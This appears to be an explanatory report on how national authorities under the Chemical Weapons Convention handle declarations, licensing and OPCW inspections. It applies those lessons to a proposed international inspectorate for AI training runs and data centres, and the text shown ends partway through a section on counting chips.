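# National authorities between AI companies and an international inspectorate

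## The chemical weapons treaty and the proposals for inspecting AI

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the development, production, stockpiling, transfer and use of chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), an international body in The Hague, checks that governments comply, partly by inspecting private chemical plants. Several researchers have proposed a similar body for advanced artificial intelligence (AI), whose most capable systems also come mainly from private companies. In both cases, international inspectors have no direct authority over a company, so a government has to collect the company's data, get the inspectors access to its sites and prosecute the company if it breaks the rules. Governments' record of doing this for chemicals is some of the best evidence on whether they could do it for AI.

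A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law. A state usually signs first and takes on the full duties later, when it ratifies the treaty by formally confirming its consent. It is then called a State Party. Companies do not join treaties. If the German government promises that nobody in Germany will make nerve gas, the promise binds Germany. It affects a German chemical firm only through German law, which requires the firm to report certain chemicals, admit inspectors and avoid certain products.

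An inspectorate is the international body whose staff check that states keep a treaty. Some treaties have none, including the Biological Weapons Convention, which relies on states to report on themselves. The Soviet Union broke that convention by running a secret weapons programme, which defectors later exposed (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*).

### The Convention and the OPCW

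The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997 and has 193 States Parties. Together they form a Conference, which elects an Executive Council of 41 members. A Director-General runs the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) day to day and heads its staff, the Technical Secretariat. The OPCW's founders modelled it on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has inspected nuclear material under agreements with states for decades. The OPCW is much smaller. It has about 100 inspectors, while the IAEA carries out some 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, an article by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari that Uppsala University published in June 2026.

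The Convention sorts the chemicals of most concern into three lists, called schedules, and the OPCW inspects industrial plants that handle listed chemicals above set quantities. It also inspects plants that make large amounts of other organic chemicals, because their owners could convert some of them to make chemical weapons.

Each state sends the OPCW a declaration, a formal statement of its facilities and activities. The OPCW checks the declaration through routine inspections, which are regular visits to declared sites. A State Party that suspects another of breaking the Convention can request a challenge inspection, which asks the OPCW to inspect any site at short notice, whether or not it was declared. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) gives the notice period as 12 hours. The OPCW can also send fact-finding missions when someone alleges that a state has broken the Convention.

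The OPCW cannot punish violators severely. In 2021 it suspended some of Syria's rights as a member because Syria had violated the Convention. Stricter measures then stalled in the UN Security Council, where Russia, which holds a veto, backed Syria. Wasil concludes that the OPCW and the IAEA establish facts, while enforcement depends on what states, above all the great powers, want to do about them. The OPCW therefore depends on governments both for access to companies and for consequences when it finds violations.

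### Training runs, thresholds and data centres

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. In a training run, computers adjust these numbers step by step, usually using huge quantities of text or other data, until the model performs well. Engineers measure the size of a run by the total number of arithmetic operations it takes (floating-point operations, or FLOP). A rule with a computation threshold applies only to runs that take more than a set number of these operations.

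Treaty designers like such thresholds because only somebody with a very large installation can cross them in a useful time. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a model text linked to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants governments to prevent superintelligent AI, measures computing power in units of one Nvidia H100 chip, which performs about 990 trillion operations a second. With an illustrative threshold of 10²⁶ operations, 16 such chips, the largest cluster that the draft leaves unmonitored, would need about 200 years at full speed to reach it. A cluster of 100,000 would need just under 12 days. Real runs never reach full speed, so both would take longer, but the gap between them would remain.

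Such installations sit in data centres, buildings full of networked computers with their own power supply and cooling. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that a large training run requires chips, electricity and coordination, and leaves evidence before the model is finished. This makes it reasonable to inspect. But the same cluster may also serve ordinary commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes, so an inspector who comes to count operations may also learn a good deal about those uses.

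Many governments have set up an AI safety institute, a public body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. Wasil and colleagues say the institutes exist to measure those risks, improve testing methods and share research. The British and American institutes both dropped "safety" from their names in 2025, but the older term is still convenient for the whole group.

### The reference agreement

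Proposals for AI treaties differ widely, so it helps to focus on one example. Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, describes an agreement between the United States and China on large training runs. Each side would declare in advance any run that used more than a set amount of computation on covered chips, and would forbid any such run that was not both declared and monitored. National law would require laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records, which show whether anyone has altered them. A jointly controlled technical secretariat would receive a narrow selection of those records and compare them with chip inventories and other monitoring. If it found a discrepancy, it would request managed access, which lets inspectors check compliance while protecting unrelated secrets. The two governments would agree beforehand on what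 counts as a serious breach and what happens after one.

Under this bargain, a declared and monitored run can be as large as its owner can afford, and each government gains warning of what the other is building.

The reference agreement is Daley's case with two changes. It is open to any state because, as Daley notes, a real regime would need the cooperation of other countries that host chips, cloud services and training capacity. Each State Party also appoints one national body to deal with the inspectorate, modelled on the National Authority that the Chemical Weapons Convention requires of its members.

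A company that plans a run above the threshold reports it to the national body, which checks the report and includes it in the state's declaration to the inspectorate. The inspectorate compares the declaration with information from other sources. If the declaration shows a cluster of 20,000 chips but supply records suggest that 30,000 went to the site, the inspectorate asks the national body for access, and government officials take the inspectors to the data centre. The company and the inspectorate deal with each other only through the national body, so the arrangement works no better than the national body does.

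Daley acknowledges that the case assumes governments have an interest in restraint, which no inspection scheme can create. A government that expected a short lead in AI to become permanent would have little reason to warn its rival. Computation is also only a proxy for what a model can do. Developers keep finding ways to get more from the same number of operations, and some recent models gain new abilities by computing for longer when they answer, with no new training run to declare. A developer might also split one training run among several firms or countries. If the run were split among countries, each national body in the reference agreement would see only its own part.

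### Where AI diplomacy stands

As of early December 2026, no AI treaty with inspections exists. The United States and China have agreed to little more than talks.

During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in late September, the two governments set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed on a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House announced that both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, kept to "artificial intelligence" in its report, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). Nobody defined an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was also unclear what each side would have to report to the other. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, immediately set a limit,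 writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account, Xi called for closer coordination against the security risks of AI and said that AI must always remain under human control (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). A day later, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved. Neither side has explained how that would work in practice (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military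 AI*, 2026). Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese firms rent (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The two leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

None of this gives anyone the right to enter a data centre or read its logs, and Kratsios's remark suggests that the US government would currently refuse an inspectorate. Any claim about how an inspectorate would work is therefore inferred from other treaties or from proposals.

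### The OPCW as a model, and where it fits badly

The better-known proposal is an "IAEA for AI", which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, helped to popularise. Others favour the OPCW as a model. The MIRI-linked draft would ban the development of superintelligence altogether and create an agency with a Conference of the Parties, an Executive Council and a Technical Secretariat. According to its annotations, the structure and the names come from the OPCW. The IAEA influenced the council, where five of the 15 seats would go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council. The draft would also oblige each party to "prohibit and prevent" forbidden work within its borders, so each government would be responsible for the companies there, as under the chemical treaty.

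Andersson Sundén and colleagues also favour the OPCW as a model, but they draw on different evidence. They used a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015 to study who carries out inspections. Treaties between two states relied on the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time. Treaties among many states used inspectors from an international institution 47.4% of the time, about ten times the rate for two-party treaties. The researchers consider this strong precedent for an AI inspectorate. That reading is generous because the figure is just under half, though the gap between the two groups is large. The team proposes a new organisation with an institutional structure modelled on the OPCW's, especially in how it involves industry. Continuous monitoring of indicators such as electricity use, chip exports and cloud services would come first, with on-site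 inspection as a backstop.

The same figures suggest that a deal between Washington and Beijing alone would more likely use American and Chinese inspectors than a secretariat. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 is a precedent. Under it, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years, and Soviet inspectors watched a Utah plant owned by a private company, Hercules. The US government had to answer for what happened at the company's gate even though no international body was involved.

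Andersson Sundén and colleagues name three respects in which the comparison between arms control and AI breaks down. One is dual use, the fact that the same equipment serves peaceful and dangerous ends. Sarin has no civilian use, they write, whereas one cluster of chips can train both medical models and cyberweapons. An inspector would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, which is harder than testing whether a substance is present. They slightly overstate a real difference, since much of chemistry is also dual-use. Phosgene was a poison gas in the First World War and is now a routine ingredient of plastics, and the OPCW inspects ordinary factories because of such overlaps. The reference agreement also avoids the hardest form of the problem because its inspectors check the amount of computation and need not decide whether a model is dangerous, although that amount may stop being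 a good indicator of danger.

Pay is a more obvious obstacle. Inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn between $80,000 and $130,000 a year, by the team's figures, while a senior engineer on frontier AI may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. The OPCW also caps service at seven years, which already drives experienced people out. Placing national bodies between the companies and the international inspectorate would worsen the shortage, because every State Party with large data centres would also need such people and would be bidding against the companies it supervises.

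The last difference is how quickly the rules go out of date. The inspection procedures of 1997 still largely work for chemical weapons, but AI capabilities change in cycles of six to 24 months, so the rules for inspecting them would need constant revision. Under the MIRI-linked draft, the Director-General could change a computation threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would need the Executive Council's approval to last beyond thirty days. Companies answer to domestic law, however, so a new threshold would not bind them until a parliament acted, unless the law already let a ministry adopt new figures by order.

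## What a National Authority is and what it does

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires little of a National Authority beyond keeping its government in contact with the OPCW and other States Parties. Governments have added most of the work these authorities are known for, such as collecting company data, licensing dangerous chemicals and escorting inspectors, and they have organised it in different ways.

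### What the treaty requires

The OPCW's published text of *Article VII* of the Convention mentions a National Authority in only one of its seven paragraphs. Paragraph 4 requires each State Party to choose or create such an office as its "focal point for effective liaison" with the OPCW and other member governments. When the Convention takes effect for a State Party, it must also tell the OPCW which office it has chosen.

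The other six paragraphs put duties on the state and let it decide who carries them out. Paragraph 1 requires it to adopt the measures it needs to implement the Convention, including criminal laws that ban people and companies from doing what the Convention bans states from doing. Paragraph 2 requires states to give one another legal assistance, and paragraph 3 makes the safety of people and the environment the top priority. Paragraph 5 requires the state to tell the OPCW which laws and administrative measures it has adopted, and paragraph 7 requires it to cooperate with the OPCW and assist the Technical Secretariat. Paragraph 6 protects only information that the state receives in confidence from the OPCW, so a company that hands data to its own government has to rely on domestic law to protect it.

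Article VII does not mention collecting data, licensing or escorting. Much of that work comes from other parts of the Convention, which are also addressed to the state. Article VI requires states to ensure that toxic chemicals are used only for peaceful purposes. States must therefore regulate and oversee what companies do with these chemicals, according to *National Implementation Measures*, a guide from VERTIC, a London organisation that helps governments draft such laws. Escorting is optional. The Convention's verification annex, in the copy kept by the Federation of American Scientists, defines escorts as people whom the inspected state may appoint to accompany the inspectors.

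The OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention National Implementation Framework* (2019), a guide for governments, lists submitting declarations and receiving inspections as obligations. It lists as best practices comparing company figures with other sources, catching discrepancies before a declaration leaves the country, and making plants keep the records behind their figures. The quality of a declaration therefore depends heavily on how much checking a government chooses to do.

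### Regulators, diplomats and inspectors

A regulator writes rules for companies, issues permits and punishes violations. Some National Authorities are also regulators. Britain's National Authority licenses the most dangerous chemicals, and its ministry can prosecute offenders, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance*. The American National Authority leaves most regulation of industry to another department.

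Diplomats negotiate and vote for the state in the OPCW's Conference and Executive Council, while the National Authority handles the technical correspondence. For example, it may have to explain why its country's export figure for a chemical does not match the importing country's figure. Answering such a question requires some knowledge of chemistry and contact with the exporter, which an embassy seldom has.

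Inspectors work for the OPCW. Under Indian law, an "inspector" is someone designated by the OPCW's Technical Secretariat, while the officials who enforce the law at home are "enforcement officers". Indian officials who escort OPCW inspectors must balance two duties. In a handbook, India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention instructs escorts to make sure that the inspection follows its mandate and to protect the plant's confidential information and interests.

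### The path of one figure

Suppose a British plant made 12 tonnes of thiodiglycol in 2024. Manufacturers use this liquid in inks and dyes, but a chemist can also turn it into mustard gas, so it is on the Convention's Schedule 2. The plant logs the amount in its production records. The National Authority then serves the company a notice under the Chemical Weapons Act 1996, requiring it to complete an online form by a set date.

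The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance notes* (2025) set out what the company must report. The company describes the site and each plant, including the plant's production capacity, and states the total amount of the chemical it made or used and why. It also lists imports and exports by country, to three significant figures, and gives details of its suppliers and customers. Missing the deadline without a reasonable excuse is an offence, and so is knowingly giving false information.

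The company also chooses one of four confidentiality levels for the data. Even at the lowest, "not restricted", the OPCW must ask the National Authority before releasing the data, and the National Authority asks the company.

*Chemical Weapons Convention*, the CWC UK National Authority's guide to the online system, explains that British officials review every form and may return it for correction. They then combine the company's data with everyone else's and send the national declaration to the OPCW through a secure online channel. The Convention allows 90 days after the end of the year, so the 2024 figures were due by 31 March 2025. Britain sent them on 18 March.

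How much the OPCW learns about the plant depends on the amount of chemical involved. For thiodiglycol, a site must make its own declaration above one tonne a year, and the OPCW may routinely inspect it above ten tonnes. At 12 tonnes, the OPCW could inspect the plant in the example. At five tonnes, it would know about the site but could not select it for a routine inspection. At 800 kilograms, the company would still have to report to the British government, but the OPCW would see the amount only as part of a national total.

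Other countries use much the same process with slightly different dates. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Activities Involving Schedule 2 Chemicals*, a set of US Commerce Department rules, requires companies to report on the past year by 28 February. That leaves the government about a month to check the forms and compile the declaration. The Government of Canada's *Declarations Regulations (Chemical Weapons Convention)* (2010) set the same deadline, and Canadian companies report directly to their National Authority.

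Companies also declare Schedule 2 work they expect to do in the coming year. The OPCW must receive those plans at least 60 days before the year begins, and American companies have to file theirs by 3 September, about four months before the year begins.

Small differences between national rules change what the OPCW sees. The British guidance gives the example of three plants on one site that make 50, 30 and 45 kilograms of a chemical with a declaration threshold of 100 kilograms. The site's total is 125 kilograms, so the company must declare all three plants. Under the American rules a single plant has to exceed the threshold, so a company with an identical site in the United States would have nothing to declare.

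Trade figures can differ in the same way. If an American firm exports only 700 kilograms of thiodiglycol in a year, all to one British customer, it is below the one-tonne threshold and need not report the sale. The British customer must report the import because Britain requires reports of any quantity. The two national totals then differ by 700 kilograms, although both companies obeyed the law. An AI agreement would face the same problem if one country counted computation by data centre and another by company, so the counting rule would have to be in the treaty itself.

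### A year's work in Britain

The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026) gives an unusually full account of one National Authority. The office is part of the department and covers Britain, the Crown Dependencies and the Overseas Territories. It contacts about 350 organisations each year, including companies and universities. The table shows how many of them submitted each type of declaration in 2025 about their 2024 activity, and how many inspections the OPCW carried out in each category.

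| Category | Organisations declaring | OPCW inspections in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 (nerve agents, blister agents and similar) | 1 | 1 |
| Schedule 2 | 9 | 0 |
| Schedule 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Other organic chemicals in large amounts | 66 | 3 |
| Smaller amounts and trade, declared as national totals | 253 | Not applicable |

A fifth inspection covered the site where Britain stores and destroys old chemical weapons. That site and the Schedule 1 facility are both at Porton Down, a government defence laboratory, so only three of the year's five routine inspections were at industrial sites. Inspectors took samples for analysis at one of these.

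Most of the authority's contacts are organisations that the OPCW knows only through national totals. Their number has fallen only slightly, from 281 in 2004 to 253 in 2025, while the number of sites declaring large amounts of other organic chemicals has halved since 1997, from 132 to 66. Britain's declared industry has therefore shrunk much faster than the work of collecting data. The government also knows far more about the country's chemical activity than the OPCW does, and the OPCW has no routine way to check the small firms behind the totals.

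Inspections take up less of the year, but their number is hard to predict. Britain received one in 2022, six in 2023, ten in 2024 and five in 2025. The authority still has to keep people ready for them.

The authority also licenses organisations to produce, possess or use Schedule 1 chemicals for medical, pharmaceutical or research purposes. In 2025, 11 organisations received licences, and two of them were allowed to produce the chemicals. Before granting a licence, officials visit the laboratory with defence scientists, and a police adviser reviews its security. An importer must apply at least 60 days ahead, which gives the authority time to notify the OPCW 30 days before the shipment.

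The authority says it met every OPCW deadline in 2025 and that the inspections left no unresolved issues. The OPCW keeps its own record of when declarations arrive and what inspectors find, so it would easily spot a false claim about either. The public has less information to check these claims against, though the Chemical Weapons Act requires the government to report to Parliament every year.

### Four ways to organise the work

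The Convention lets each state decide what form its National Authority takes. According to the OPCW, a country with little chemical industry may need only one or two people in an existing ministry, while a country with a large industry may need a separate agency. Britain, the United States, China and India have chosen different arrangements.

In Britain, one office does nearly everything. The same officials collect the data, send the declaration, arrange the inspections and issue most of the licences, so a company always knows whom to call, and an inspector's question can go straight to the people who reviewed the form. But the business ministry issues export licences, and outside scientists and police help to assess laboratories. A small specialist team inside a ministry with much larger concerns is also vulnerable when a few experienced people leave or the minister is focused on other matters.

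In the United States, the State Department is the National Authority and the Commerce Department deals with industry. Title 22 of the U.S. Code makes the Secretary of State the director of the National Authority and requires coordination with the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Justice. An executive order of June 1999 directed Commerce to write the rules for industry, subject to the National Authority's approval. Commerce can obtain warrants for inspections and take away a company's export privileges. A Commerce official leads the host team, the government group that accompanies OPCW inspectors at industrial sites.

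The American split leaves diplomacy to diplomats and companies to a department that already knows them. The drawbacks are that the National Authority learns about companies secondhand and that two departments have to agree before anything changes. Commerce's rules also exclude Defense and Energy department sites, even those run by contractors, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Information and Overview of the Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations*, so other parts of the government have to cover them. Because the Energy Department runs some of the country's largest supercomputers, an AI authority built on the same division would need a separate arrangement for them from the start.

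China coordinates the work through a joint meeting of several ministries, with a permanent office in the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Provinces have their own implementation agencies, and so do some cities and counties with a large chemical industry. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), reports that the country had received 710 OPCW inspections by March 2025. Britain had received 227 by the end of 2025.

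A country with so many plants probably needs officials close to them, and a meeting of ministries can settle disputes that a single office could not. But a figure may pass through a county, a province and a ministry before it reaches The Hague. Each step is another chance for an error or for a local official to protect an important employer. Outsiders also find it harder to tell which body is responsible for a wrong number.

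India set up a dedicated National Authority with strong powers of its own. Under *The Chemical Weapons Convention Act, 2000*, it collects data, prepares declarations, carries out its own inspections and escorts OPCW inspectors. It can order a company to close and have its electricity or water cut off. No other authority in this comparison has such direct means of forcing a company to comply.

However, the Act places the Indian body under the control of the central government, which may refuse to allow an inspection of a chemical weapons production facility on grounds of national security or economic interest. Giving such a body legal powers also takes time. Most of the Act took effect only in July 2005, eight years after the Convention became binding on India.

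For an AI agreement, the British form would probably suit a country with a few large developers, because a small group of specialists could know all of them well. A country with data centres in many regions would need something closer to the Chinese network. The American and Indian cases suggest that the authority's place in government matters less than whether someone has the power to compel a company to answer, and how quickly the authority can reach whoever holds that power.

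### An authority without power over companies

Under the treaty, a government can name one official in its foreign ministry as its National Authority, even if that official answers the OPCW's letters but has no legal power to demand anything from a company. Paragraph 4 requires only a focal point for liaison.

The word "effective" describes contact with the OPCW and other states, and the paragraph does not mention companies. The wording therefore gives only limited support to the argument that liaison is ineffective if the official cannot obtain an answer. The OPCW's guide says that an effective National Authority needs money, staff and knowledge. It also describes the authority as a coordinator of other agencies, so one of them can hold the power to compel a company.

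If no agency has that power, the state is probably in breach of paragraph 1 or Article VI, but it still has a National Authority. A list of countries that have designated one is therefore weak evidence of what those countries can do. If an AI treaty copied paragraph 4 word for word, nearly every government could comply within a week by naming an official, and the inspectorate would still have no way to learn what was happening in a data centre.

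### What an AI counterpart would have to do

The reference agreement needs a National Authority that does more than serve as a contact point and that works faster than the chemical treaty requires. Under the chemical treaty's timetable, a training run that ended in January might not be declared as past activity until the end of March the following year, 14 months later. The declaration of planned activity would help only if the developer had settled its plans before the year began.

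The American rule for a change of plan is a better starting point. A company that decides during the year to expand its Schedule 2 work beyond certain limits must tell the Commerce Department 15 days before the expansion starts. Yet a cluster of 100,000 chips could cross the illustrative threshold in less time. With the same notice, the national body would have about two weeks to check the company's report and get the declaration to the inspectorate before such a run begins, roughly half the time the American government has for its annual chemical figures.

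Each State Party would need someone to perform the functions below. The National Authority must handle liaison itself, but other agencies could perform the rest if the authority can call on them in time. Licensing is not included because the reference agreement does not limit the size of declared runs.

1. Liaison: keep a contact point that the inspectorate and other states can reach at any hour, with staff who understand the technical questions.
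2. Identification: find every developer, cloud provider and cluster operator that might carry out a run above the threshold, including those that have not come forward.
3. Collection: require companies to report a run before it starts and to keep tamper-evident records of it.
4. Checking: compare the reports with chip inventories, electricity use and other evidence, and add together the parts of a run that several companies in the country have shared.
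5. Declaration: send the inspectorate a complete declaration on time, and correct it when a developer changes its plans.
6. Confidentiality: protect company secrets inside the government, and protect whatever the inspectorate supplies in confidence.
7. Hosting: get inspectors into a data centre at short notice, provide the host team and arrange managed access.
8. Follow-up: obtain answers when the inspectorate finds a discrepancy, and have the power to stop an undeclared run and bring a prosecution, or quick access to an agency that does.
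9. Rule changes: put new thresholds and counting rules into domestic law quickly enough to keep pace with the treaty.

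## How a national escort team runs an international inspection

When OPCW inspectors visit an American chemical plant, a host team led by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stays with them. The federal rules for these visits, BIS's *Initial and Routine Inspections of Declared Facilities*, describe a visit in detail from the first message to the final report. BIS's *CWC Industry Inspection Preparation Handbook* adds practical advice for companies.

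### Notice and consent

Suppose a plant in Ohio made 12 tonnes of thiodiglycol last year, which is above the ten-tonne level for routine inspections. The OPCW must tell the State Department, as the US National Authority, at least 48 hours before its inspectors reach the plant. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, the department has one hour to acknowledge the message. US rules then require it to send written notice to the plant's owner and operator within six hours, or as soon as possible after that. BIS separately asks the company whether it consents to the inspection and whether it wants help preparing.

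If the company does not consent within four hours, BIS seeks an administrative warrant, a court order that allows a regulatory inspection without evidence of a crime. If both periods run in full, BIS has 38 hours left to obtain the warrant before the inspectors are due. A challenge inspection would require a criminal warrant, which BIS would help the Department of Justice seek, according to BIS's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (2006).

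A company that consents agrees to show the inspectors any area, item or record they need for their task, and to let them interview its staff. The main exception is controlled military technology.

If the company wants help, BIS sends an advance team at the government's expense to work on the briefing, the records and the inspection plan. The team usually comes one or two days after the OPCW's message, so at a Schedule 2 plant it may arrive only just before the inspectors. Schedule 3 plants and makers of other organic chemicals have shorter inspections and more time to prepare.

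| Type of site | Minimum notice of a routine inspection | Maximum length |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 24 hours before inspectors enter the country | Set in an agreement for the site |
| Schedule 2 | 48 hours before they reach the plant | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 and other organic chemicals | 120 hours before they reach the plant | 24 hours |

Britain starts earlier, sending officials to every newly declared Schedule 2 site above the threshold to explain what an inspection involves, according to the UK National Authority's guide *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016).

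### Inside the plant

The inspected government has to get the inspectors from their point of entry to the plant within 12 hours. British escorts meet them at the airport, check their passports against the OPCW's notice and compare the contents of their sealed bags with a list of approved equipment.

At the plant, company staff brief both teams for up to three hours on the layout, the safety rules and the declared production. The inspectors need this because a declaration contains little about how a plant works. The 96-hour inspection period begins only after the briefing.

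A "windshield tour" of the whole site usually follows. The inspectors then trace the chemical through the plant, from raw material storage along the pipes to the reaction vessels, which they view from outside, and on to the waste area. They also look for signs of Schedule 1 production. BIS's *Lessons learned from industry inspections* lists many, including decontamination equipment, blast protection and emergency shelters. Ordinary plants often have some of these for good reasons, which the staff have to explain.

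The records review at a Schedule 2 plant relies on a simple calculation called a material balance:

opening stock + amount produced = amount transferred + closing stock

If the Ohio plant began the year with two tonnes of thiodiglycol, made 12 and shipped 11, it should have three left. If its tanks hold only 2.8 tonnes, the staff have to account for the missing 200 kilograms, perhaps as waste or residue in drums. Inspectors ask to see this balance for the past three years and the current year to date, and check selected batch records against the summary figures.

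Inspectors may interview any employee, with a government official present. The official can object that a question is irrelevant. If the lead inspector insists, the question goes to the government in writing, and the inspectors can record any refusal in their report.

They may also ask for samples, which plant staff usually take while the inspectors watch. In the United States, the inspectors may test these only for listed chemicals that the company did not declare, unless the two sides agree otherwise. They analyse the samples on site where possible, with portable equipment that weighs about a tonne, according to the Canadian National Authority's *Inspections*. If a sample has to leave the site, at least two laboratories chosen by the OPCW analyse it. The inspected state may keep part of every sample so that it can check the results.

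### The findings

Within 24 hours of finishing the inspection, the inspectors review their written preliminary findings with the host team and the company. The host team can suggest corrections. Both team leaders sign the document, but the government's signature only confirms that it has seen the contents. The inspectors have ten days to complete a final report. The company can send comments to BIS, and the report goes to the OPCW's Director-General within 30 days of the inspection.

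The inspectors sort any problems by seriousness rather than giving a pass or fail. In the UKNA's examples, a wrong address is a minor discrepancy that the company can correct in its next declaration. An undeclared plant may be an "issue requiring further attention", which the government has to resolve by correcting the declaration and sending it again. The most serious finding is an "uncertainty". Inspectors may record one if missing records prevent them from calculating the material balance, or if they see too little of the site to rule out Schedule 1 production.

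Uncertainties are very rare, but they suggest to every other member that the country may be breaking the treaty. In Britain, the company responsible could be prosecuted for keeping inadequate records or blocking access. A government therefore has its own reasons to make a company cooperate, even while its officials help the company protect its secrets.

### What the host team can refuse

The Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office's *Inspection Information for Producers and Users of Chemicals* calls the office's escorts an "intermediary" between the inspectors and the company. It also says the office and the company together form the inspected State Party, so the escorts mediate a discussion in which they also represent one side.

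The escorts guide the inspectors through the site and the paperwork, and they protect information that has nothing to do with the treaty. When an inspector wants something that the company would rather withhold, the escorts negotiate, often by offering another way to prove the same point. They also attend the interviews and may observe every other activity, so the government has its own account if someone later disputes the findings.

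A British host team usually consists of two officials and a technical adviser from the defence laboratory at Porton Down. Canada sends two escorts because the inspectors, usually four, may split into two groups.

In the United States, the host team's leader decides whether an inspector's request to see an area, building, item or record is reasonable. BIS says the leader must base this decision on the treaty's requirements, so inconvenience to the company should not be enough to justify a refusal. Canada's lead escort similarly decides what information a plant must provide to show that Canada is complying.

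The treaty gives the inspectors rights that limit this discretion. They choose what to inspect and may examine any records they consider relevant. They can have photographs taken and contact their headquarters at any time. Canada allows neither the company nor the government to read the inspectors' outgoing faxes. Escorts must not delay the inspectors. A government can reject individual inspectors from the OPCW's list in advance, but it cannot remove anyone from an inspection team after receiving notice of the inspection.

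The inspectors' freedom also depends on the type of site. At a Schedule 3 plant, they can go beyond the declared part of the site to clear up an ambiguity only if the escorts agree, according to *Chemical Industry Inspections*, an Indian National Authority training manual for escorts.

Nobody at the plant has the authority to settle a dispute over what is reasonable. The inspectors cannot force their way in, but their final report must describe how well the government cooperated. If cooperation was poor, the Director-General asks the government for an explanation and, if serious doubts remain, informs the Executive Council. The host team's leader can therefore refuse a request but cannot keep the refusal from the OPCW. That might not deter a government determined to hide something.

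### Managed access

Most disagreements end in managed access. The company may black out unrelated figures, remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers or limit how many inspectors enter a room. The host team can also plan a route that avoids sensitive areas. BIS suggests that a company "hide in place", which means leaving equipment uncovered and drawing no attention to it.

Another technique is random selective access, in which the inspectors choose one building or filing cabinet from many and see only that one. Since the company cannot predict their choice, it would have to clean up everything to be sure of hiding a violation.

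The UKNA warns companies to use these methods sparingly because routine use makes inspectors suspicious and leads to more requests. A company that hides something must also find another way to show that it is complying. If it covers a control panel, for example, it might offer the batch records from the same equipment.

Companies have to identify their own secrets, because BIS treats information as confidential only if the company has told the host team that it is. This is sensible because officials cannot know which valve setting gives a firm its advantage. But a small company with two days' notice may overlook something valuable.

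Neither the company nor the host team can release military technology covered by the International Traffic in Arms Regulations without the US government's authorisation. An American host team may therefore have to refuse a request that would otherwise be reasonable under the treaty. The company must point out any covered technology it knows about.

### Facility agreements

A facility agreement can settle some of these arguments before a visit. It is a contract between the government and the OPCW that sets the procedures for inspecting one site. Every declared Schedule 1 facility must have one. Schedule 2 plants usually get one too, unless the company and the OPCW agree it is unnecessary. Other American plants get one only if they ask.

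The inspectors and the host team draft the agreement during a visit. In Canada, the government and the OPCW have 90 days from the first inspection to conclude it, and the OPCW's Executive Council must approve it. An American company may comment on the draft and, as far as practicable, observe the negotiations, but it is not a party to the agreement. The company can still refuse consent to a later inspection, in which case BIS must seek a warrant.

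### The same visit at an AI data centre

The visit described here is an inference from the chemical rules and from technical proposals, with invented figures.

In the earlier example from the reference agreement, a company has declared 20,000 chips, but supply records suggest it has 30,000. Suppose the chips are H100-class and the company has also declared one finished training run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. At 40% of full speed, the declared chips would have needed about 175 days for that run. The suspected extra 10,000 could cross the illustrative threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about 290 days at the same speed. The National Authority puts together a host team at the inspectorate's request.

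#### What each side needs

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) identifies models, data and code as the information that most needs protection. A model's parameters, also called its weights, are the most valuable part. A competitor who copies them has the product itself, rather than the clue a glimpse of a chemical reactor would give. At two bytes each, a trillion weights take up two terabytes and fit on a portable drive. Training code reveals methods that rivals would like to copy. Customers' data may include medical records or legal files belonging to people who have nothing to do with the treaty.

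The inspectors need to know how many chips the site has, whether the declared run took place as described, and what the remaining chips were doing. They do not need to read the weights or customers' files, although some checks have to use them. Baker and colleagues add that a full verification system must search for hidden data centres, which inspectors cannot do by visiting a known one.

#### Counting chips

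Counting the chips is the part of the visit most like a chemical inspection. A site with 30,000 chips, eight to a server, would have 3,750 servers. Two pairs of inspectors, each pair checking one server a minute, could check them all in about 31 hours. A site with 100,000 chips would take them more than 100 hours, so they would have to check a random selection to stay within a 96-hour limit. The host team could cover customers' names and choose the route, much as it would at a chemical plant.

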